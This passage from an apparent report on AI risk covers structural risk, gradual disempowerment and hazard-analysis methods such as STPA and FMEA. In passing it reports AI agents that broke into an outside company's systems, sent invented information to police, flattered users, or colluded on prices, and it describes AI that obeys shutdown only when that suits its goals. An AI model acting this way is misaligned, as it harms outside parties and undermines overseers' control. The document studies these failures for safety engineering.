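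Nobody can give a reliable figure for the share of AI harm that comes from systems functioning as built. An analyst needs the system's specification and logs to apply the replacement test, but public databases mostly hold general information, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes. Developers have the details but little incentive to publish them.

### Structural risk

The flash crash raises the possibility that competent, well-meaning people could make a much larger disaster likely without any system breaking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this kind of danger structural. They start from the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and on one person, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, who might have prevented it by behaving better.

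Technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On a disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped the war to start and spread. If so, the trains contributed to the war while running exactly as intended.

The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that in many such situations changing one person's behaviour leaves the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They conclude that reducing structural risk often requires people to change their behaviour together, through laws, institutions or international agreements.

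Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most serious example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a country might fear losing its weapons and strike first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They leave open how plausible this is.

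The market cases support the premise that improving one participant may not be enough to prevent harm, since traders' precautions worsened the flash crash. Structural risk extends the replacement test from replacing a part with a faultless one to replacing an owner with a more careful one. The evidence is not conclusive, because the crash might not have happened if the selling program had had a price limit.

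Uber is a weaker example than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. Writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, they attributed the disabled emergency brake to engineers' fear of looking bad beside competitors and to pressure to impress a new chief executive. The NTSB found technical reasons for disabling Volvo's braking system, including radar interference. Commercial pressure may still have influenced Uber's choices, but Uber could have made its car much safer without waiting for its competitors.

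Calling a risk structural can also make it easier to excuse negligence. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says that "structural" seems to imply that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, but people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. OpenAI faced competitive pressure in July 2026, but it could still have stopped its evaluation after the warnings.

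### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how a similar process could affect a whole society. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future through many small, locally sensible decisions to hand work to AI. No AI system would have to seek power. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures now produce outcomes that broadly suit people, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
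2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces much of that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
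5. Problems in one system can worsen another, as when a company uses its wealth to influence laws that then increase its wealth.
6. If several systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The most distinctive part of the argument is the implicit influence in the second premise, which people have because businesses and governments need them. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses need people both to produce things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as an example of what happens when this dependence weakens. Such states need less tax from their citizens and can be less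 responsive to them. The example is only partial, because oil states still need human officials and soldiers. The researchers acknowledge that the importance of implicit influence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

They expect competition to make the process hard to resist. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one system can also strain another. If a government taxes AI profits and distributes the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

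This would be harm from working systems on the largest possible scale. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can occur while each AI system successfully follows its local goals. Replacing each system with a faultless copy would not help and might speed up the drift.

The cases give the fourth premise its best support. TikTok's feed optimizes for attention, and the simulated pricing programs learned to keep prices high without instructions to collude. The evidence for the fifth is much weaker. The flash crash spread from futures to shares, but both are part of the financial system, and none of the cases shows AI-driven economic power reshaping a country's laws or culture.

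None of the cases tests the second, third or sixth premise, because none involved an institution that had stopped needing people. People usually corrected the problem. Researchers exposed the hospital score's bias, an exchange's automatic pause gave human and automated traders time to return, and officials are still pressing TikTok to change its feed.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time for correction

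Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. New capabilities can arrive quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and people have to change how they work. Factories didn't gain much from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

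Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would not be allowed to run a factory. They expect regulators and markets to punish carelessness too. Waymo, for instance, has prospered with cautious deployment, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They consider inequality, job losses and the erosion of democracy serious dangers, but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not answer the nuclear example.

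The cases show a weakness in relying on early tests. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, the update that made ChatGPT flattering did well in its user trial, and Anthropic's usual tests did not reveal how recklessly its models could behave. A test on minor tasks is reassuring only if its assumptions still hold when the stakes are higher. But each company changed its system after the harm became known, as those who argue for gradual correction would expect.

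Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media has gone less well than transport. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Someone's depression is much harder to attribute to a feed, the research is disputed, and regulators have been slow to act.

Slow adoption also protects less against some dangers than others. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow adoption supports their view of the labour market but not their view of misuse, since an attacker can act without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An agent can also do harm during testing, before any customer could have adopted it, as Anthropic's internal research model did when it broke into an outside company's systems.

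Their answer to such dangers is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They admit that this requires better policymaking than the US federal government has managed so far, so their optimism depends partly on work that governments have yet to do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that capabilities will keep improving quickly, calls for serious reform of institutions, and describes resilience as the most neglected defence.

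*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that institutions may adapt to AI too slowly. Aviation and medicine show that institutions can learn to manage hazards, but not that they will do so quickly enough in a new case. Institutions that improve every year can still fall behind if the systems they supervise improve faster.

Others doubt that people would let themselves be sidelined. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or political influence may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI, and they could start well before AI is able to replace them. Jedlička adds that the resulting conflict could itself be highly disruptive. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues more simply that people will keep the power to vote and regulate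 AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a possible reason: institutions may come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, because opposition helps if it comes while governments and companies still need the people who object.

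### Speed, scale, reversibility and delay

The total damage from a wrong assumption depends on how fast harm accumulates and how long it continues. A flaw that harms 1,000 new people a day for four years harms about 1.5 million people, more than one that harms a million people a day but is fixed within 24 hours. Some of the damage may be irreversible.

**Speed** was greatest in the flash crash, but everyone could see the fall, and an automatic safeguard stopped trading. Fast harm is most dangerous where nobody has built a way to pause the system, or where pausing is risky. For example, a government that fears a nuclear attack may believe that if it waits, it will lose the ability to respond.

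The **scale** of harm grows when many people depend on the same system, as ChatGPT's users do, because one training decision can affect them all. Operating at scale can also create a new hazard, as it did for Waymo's fleet during the San Francisco blackout.

**Reversibility** varied widely. Share prices soon recovered from the flash crash, and OpenAI restored its old model. But switching off X's ranking algorithm did not undo its apparent effect on political attitudes, and deaths cannot be reversed.

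The cases come closest to gradual disempowerment in the **delay** before the harm is corrected. The hospital score, for example, went uncorrected for years. Slow adoption gives people more time, but that helps only if they are measuring the right thing. An economy drifting away from people's needs might still grow quickly, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this growth could hide the loss of influence.

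No case combines all four dangers, and none shows people losing the power to intervene. Even in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could shut its models down. Evidence about a more permanent loss of control would have to come from other sources. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

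## Which hazard analysis methods find such harm beforehand

In most of the earlier cases, somebody had the information needed to foresee the harm. Uber knew that people crossed roads away from marked crossings, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy. A good hazard analysis method might have led them to act on what they knew. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems people will never foresee every accident, however carefully they look.

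### Perrow's argument and a reply

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarise it and reply to it. The theory depends on two properties of a system:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand.
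- **Tight coupling** means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, which leaves little time to intervene.

In a system with both properties, small events can combine unexpectedly, and their effects spread before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because such systems are bound to have them. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious.

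In Perrow's view, adding safety devices does not solve the problem, because each device makes the system more complex. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues agree that the two properties are dangerous, but they consider Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic. His argument is a good objection to backup parts and added protective devices, but there are other ways to make a system safer. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, use connectors that fit only the right socket, or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

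People can also limit harm without predicting its cause. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink, and the five-second trading pause in the flash crash worked similarly.

Emergency measures help only if people notice the harm. The hospital risk score predicted costs accurately, so nothing looked wrong for years and nothing would have triggered an emergency measure. When harm is slow or hidden, somebody has to think of the hazard in advance to know what to measure.

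Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people choose tightly coupled designs because they often do more or run more efficiently than looser ones. For example, sharing remote staff across the fleet let Waymo use them more efficiently, but it also let trouble in one part of the city delay cars in another. Engineers can estimate such a risk, but how much of it to accept is partly a moral and political decision.

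Perrow may therefore be right that no analysis of a complex system is complete. An incomplete analysis can still prevent whole classes of accidents, so it matters how many hazards each method helps people find.

### Comparisons of STPA with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim in their STPA handbook that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios the older methods did and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They report that in some comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA revealed its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

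A test on an accident unknown to the analysts is especially valuable because it rules out hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details of some of these tests. Studies by other researchers have had more mixed results.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group applied all three methods, using a different system for each: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The groups had two hours of training in each method, then two hours to agree on a list of software safety requirements.

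| Method | Share of known requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

On average, no method revealed even half of the known requirements. "Known" requirements are those that at least one method revealed. They exclude any that every group overlooked, so the true shares are probably lower.

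The results support the handbook's claim about thoroughness but not the one about time. STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault tree analysis. Per hour of work, the groups found about 23% of the known requirements with STPA, 21% with FMEA and 16% with fault trees. Beginners may need more time than experienced analysts, and the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours.

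The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant, but they come from only nine lists, three for each method. Counting requirements also gives trivial and vital ones equal weight. The experiment was not entirely neutral either, because a member of the researchers' group was developing software for STPA.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found a much smaller difference. They studied a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched hazards on the STPA list but eight did not, so STPA does not always find everything the older methods do.

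The researchers count nine hazards only on the STPA list, but their item-by-item comparison shows 11. The counts differ because two broad STPA hazards each match two narrower ones from the FMEA. Merging these leaves 30 distinct hazards: 11 on both lists, 11 only on the STPA list and eight only on the FMEA list.

Both FMEA and STPA revealed software errors. FMEA did so partly because Sulaman and colleagues used a version adapted to software, in which the analyst considers incorrect behaviour as well as breakdowns. STPA led to more detailed explanations of what could cause each hazard, including delayed messages between components. Neither method revealed any human errors, perhaps because the driver has little to do with this system.

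A different person carried out each analysis. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, while the STPA analyst had about five years of research experience. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

In the nuclear industry, researchers funded by EPRI, a research institute for electric power companies, compared six approaches to analysing digital control systems. The main ones were STPA, event trees and two kinds of FMEA, one starting from functions and the other from components. The researchers concluded that no single method was sufficient, according to a summary by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS.

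The NRC has also considered using STPA to simplify its guidance on digital controls. Some of the staff involved had already run into the limitations of other methods, which may have made them more receptive to STPA.

These comparisons suggest that STPA helps analysts find hazards involving software and interactions. They give little support for using STPA alone, because FMEA can reveal component failures that an STPA analyst overlooks.

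### How Google uses STPA

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use STPA to analyse hazards that could lead to outages, and a related method, CAST, to investigate incidents. They have adopted Leveson's accident model, according to an article by Google staff published by the computing association USENIX. Google reports increasing success in finding problems that engineers can fix before they cause outages. According to Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, one Google engineer has spent five years applying such methods to dozens of critical internal systems.

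Google's training slides, published by USENIX (2025), include an exercise on why someone might not roll back a production service, meaning restore an earlier version of it. Omitting this routine command is the "not given" type of unsafe control action. It can happen without anything breaking, because the person responsible might not know that users are having trouble or might expect another team to act.

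Google's continued use of STPA is evidence that the method is useful for pure software, since Google would have little reason to keep using a method that wasted its engineers' time. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives, because showing that would require trying another method on the same systems. Google has also found that it needs more trained experts. In the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google engineers discuss adapting the original method to make it more practical for commercial software.

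### Applying STPA to AI systems

Google's services are mostly ordinary software, whose behaviour somebody wrote down as code. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA also suits systems that learn from data. They analysed three:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies
- a reinforcement learning program, under development in Canada, to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes
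- text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

Three control diagrams for each system covered different parts of its development and use. The controllers in these diagrams included people and teams as well as programs. In the sepsis project, for instance, the team that prepares the data is a controller because it chooses the model's inputs.

One unsafe control action this team could take was to choose inputs that reveal whether a doctor already suspects sepsis. A model trained on them could look very accurate in tests and still give doctors little useful warning. Like the hospital risk score, it would function as built and accurately predict a poorly chosen target.

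In all three analyses, feedback was also missing between teams, such as those who collect a dataset and those who later train a model on it. An audit of the finished model could easily overlook this, because the problem lies in how the organisation works.

Rismani and colleagues found that STPA needed only a few adaptations, which they turned into PHASE, a guideline for people without training in system safety. It encourages analysts to consider a wide range of losses, such as those of privacy, creativity and diversity, and suggests consulting research on algorithmic harm and the people affected. Four people tried an early draft. The case studies show that STPA can be applied to quite different kinds of AI, but they did not test whether other analysts using PHASE would find the same hazards, or whether analysts would miss more hazards without it.

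Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, took a narrower approach. They wrote prompts to help analysts who are writing loss scenarios think of reasons why people might lose control of an AI system. One prompt describes an AI system whose goals differ from those its designers intended, so it obeys a command to stop only when stopping doesn't interfere with its goals. Others concern people who cannot process information as fast as the AI they supervise, or who have become too dependent on it to turn it off.

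The prompts cover a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI, and they apply only while the system is operating. Barrett and colleagues left out several situations that matter for the cases in this report:

- several AI agents working together
- separate AI systems that affect each other
- AI that improves or retrains itself
- systems with no single controller
- controllers that combine people and AI
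- people who deliberately undermine the controls.

Someone analysing pricing programs or the intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, would need prompts that this set does not yet include. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether their approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that trying to draw a control diagram could still be useful, because designers might discover that nobody could control the system they plan to build.

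### Using language models to do the analysis

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a small system with five components and 20 commands. With four types of unsafe control action for each command, and four types of loss scenario for each unsafe control action, analysts could end up with

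20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions and 80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios.

At five minutes for each of these 400 items, the work would take about 33 hours.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that developers of machine learning products seldom analyse hazards before harm occurs. The analysis takes too long for fast development schedules, and few developers are trained in safety engineering. Researchers have therefore begun to let language models draft parts of the analysis.

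Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's braking system and examples from the STPA handbook. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful.

The result for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had also given the model some hazards from systems unrelated to the aircraft's brakes, and 22 of its 50 scenarios concerned these. One was about a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The reviewers accepted all 22 as correct and useful. The first five scenarios, which the researchers print, all begin with a failure, malfunction or error, so an FMEA could have produced most of them.

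GPT-4o may have seen the braking example during training, because the handbook is public. The reviewers also judged only what the model wrote, so their ratings don't measure how many important hazards it missed. Those omissions matter more when people rely on a list to be thorough.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyze a less dangerous product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Going from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of some hazards, such as recommending a trail through an ecologically sensitive area.

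The analysis also included the possibility that data scientists would upgrade the chatbot's language model without properly studying the effects, because they trusted the new version's improvements. This is close to what happened with ChatGPT's April 2025 update. An analysis that takes little effort can evidently produce a relevant warning, but people still have to pick it out from the other hazards listed. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of their 50 hazards.

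Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that a program for drafting safety analyses can itself be a hazard. They applied STPA to such a program and found hazards that included failing to record what the language model had been asked, changing the model's instructions between runs, and emailing a report that still contained known errors. They used these hazards to derive eight rules for running the program safely.

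They then had language models analyse the program's design and checked the output for the same eight rules. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered all eight, while a weaker pair covered three, so the quality of an automated analysis can depend heavily on the model. Stronger instructions had no effect on coverage when the researchers repeated an earlier experiment under fixed settings, although they had seemed to lead to full coverage the first time.

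The program prevents one kind of omission by requiring the language model, for every command, to either fill in all four types of unsafe control action or explain why one does not apply. But as with the batch reactor, a table with no blank cells can still omit the context in which an accident happens.

### Four methods applied to three cases

No study has compared these methods on the main cases in this report. The table below contains estimates of what a competent analyst would plausibly have listed for three of those cases. These estimates rely on hindsight, and an analyst who already knows about an accident can make almost any method seem to predict it. The entries for ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards without faults, apply its ideas by analogy.

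| Method | False police tip | ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Pricing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A page does not load, or the model invents a fact | Ratings are missing or corrupted | The program uses an outdated price or the wrong cost |
| ISO 21448 | The prohibitions are incomplete, and the model reaches a page where a false entry matters | The model tends to flatter, and a user is mistaken or at risk | The program reacts badly to a rival's program |
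| STPA | The model sends invented information to a real organisation | The ratings reward a pleasing but harmful answer | The program keeps its price high when a rival does the same |
| Pre-release testing | Probably nothing in a small trial | Good scores, and doubts among some testers | Fairly competitive prices against scripted rivals |

The first three methods could find **the police tip**. An analyst using FMEA might well list "the model invents a fact", since language models often do, and would then record the effect. If the analyst considers only Anthropic's test, the effect is a poor example task, which sounds minor. To see the danger, the analyst has to trace the invented fact from the test to a police website.

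ISO 21448 would be more helpful here because it has developers look for conditions that turn a weakness into a hazard. The test visited web pages at random, so a careful analyst would ask what kinds of page could make an ordinary action harmful. An analyst using STPA would reach the same question by examining the context of each command, but would do so reliably only if the list of losses includes harm to people outside the test.

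The ChatGPT update combined changes that had each looked beneficial. Sulaman and colleagues note that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is generally limited to single causes. An analyst using it could therefore rate each change as acceptable and miss their combined effect.

Under ISO 21448, flattery would probably have counted as a known hazard, because OpenAI's staff had already discussed it. The company would then have had to test for it before release. An analyst using STPA could also have identified the hazard by asking when a good rating might reward a bad answer. Hazard analysis can suggest what to measure, but OpenAI needed a test to find out how strongly the new model would flatter people.

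The pricing programs are the hardest case for all four methods. A high price is not a failure, so it would not appear in an FMEA. ISO 21448 deals with physical safety, so overcharging is outside its scope, though an analyst following its approach would consider how rivals react, much as a car's designers consider other drivers.

STPA can cover financial losses, but only if the analyst lists losses to customers and includes the rival's program in the control diagram. A competition authority is better placed than a seller to do both.

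Researchers could replace this guesswork with a fairer test, in which analysts see only the documents that existed before the harm and aren't told what happened later. The test should include some systems that never caused harm, because otherwise a method that flagged everything as dangerous would get a perfect score.

### What an STPA leaves undecided

An STPA produces a list of dangerous situations but does not estimate how likely they are. Sulaman and colleagues point out that it has no step for ranking them, whereas FMEA does. In their FMEA, the analyst gives each failure scores from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplies them:

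risk priority = severity × probability × detectability.

This gives a number between 1 and 125, but it can mislead. If two failures both score 3 for detectability, a catastrophic but very unlikely one scores 15 (5 × 1 × 3), and so does a very likely one with no impact (1 × 5 × 3).

Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that probabilities are often the wrong way to think about safety. A single figure can combine many dangerous situations without describing any of them, so nobody designs a safeguard for each one. This is a good reason not to rely on probability alone, but a manager with 320 loss scenarios and enough money to deal with 20 still has to choose which 20, and STPA offers little help with that.

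No method can prove that its list is complete. The Google slides describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss", but Barrett and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a complete list.

Comparing two independent lists gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If two analysts find *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

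*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In Sulaman and colleagues' study, the STPA lists 22 hazards and the FMEA lists 19 once duplicates are merged, with 11 in common. The estimated total number of hazards is therefore 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, which suggests that about eight were missed by both.

The real number could well be higher. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, but obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. It also can't account for hazards that neither analyst was looking for.

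### Whose losses count

The harms that a hazard analysis finds depend largely on the losses that analysts choose at the start. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. They had used a risk classification system that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes.

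Dobbe argues that the people running the system needed a process model that included what a wrong accusation would do to a family. They could then have set constraints to prevent unjustified accusations, such as a proper way to challenge them. But an analyst who listed only the money lost to fraud would have had no reason to add such a constraint, and would have considered the system safe as long as it caught enough fraudsters.

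This problem is worse when the people at risk have no connection with the developer. Nobody from the Philadelphia police took part in planning Anthropic's test. PHASE encourages analysts to consult affected people, but that is hard to do when an agent chooses websites at random, because the developers don't know in advance whom it will affect. They can still list "harm to people outside the test" as a loss and limit what the agent can send.

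### When the owner already knows

Dulac and colleagues point out that few organisations exist mainly to be safe. Most exist to make products, provide services or gain knowledge, and these goals often conflict with safety.

The main example is NASA's Space Shuttle programme. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch needed to complete the International Space Station. Managers still said safety came first, but the screensavers reminded everyone of the deadline.

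NASA also knew about many of the shuttle's weaknesses. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including some with a backup. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers were in force, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem that engineers had not fully resolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch, and had tried and failed to stop it. Foam from the tank damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.
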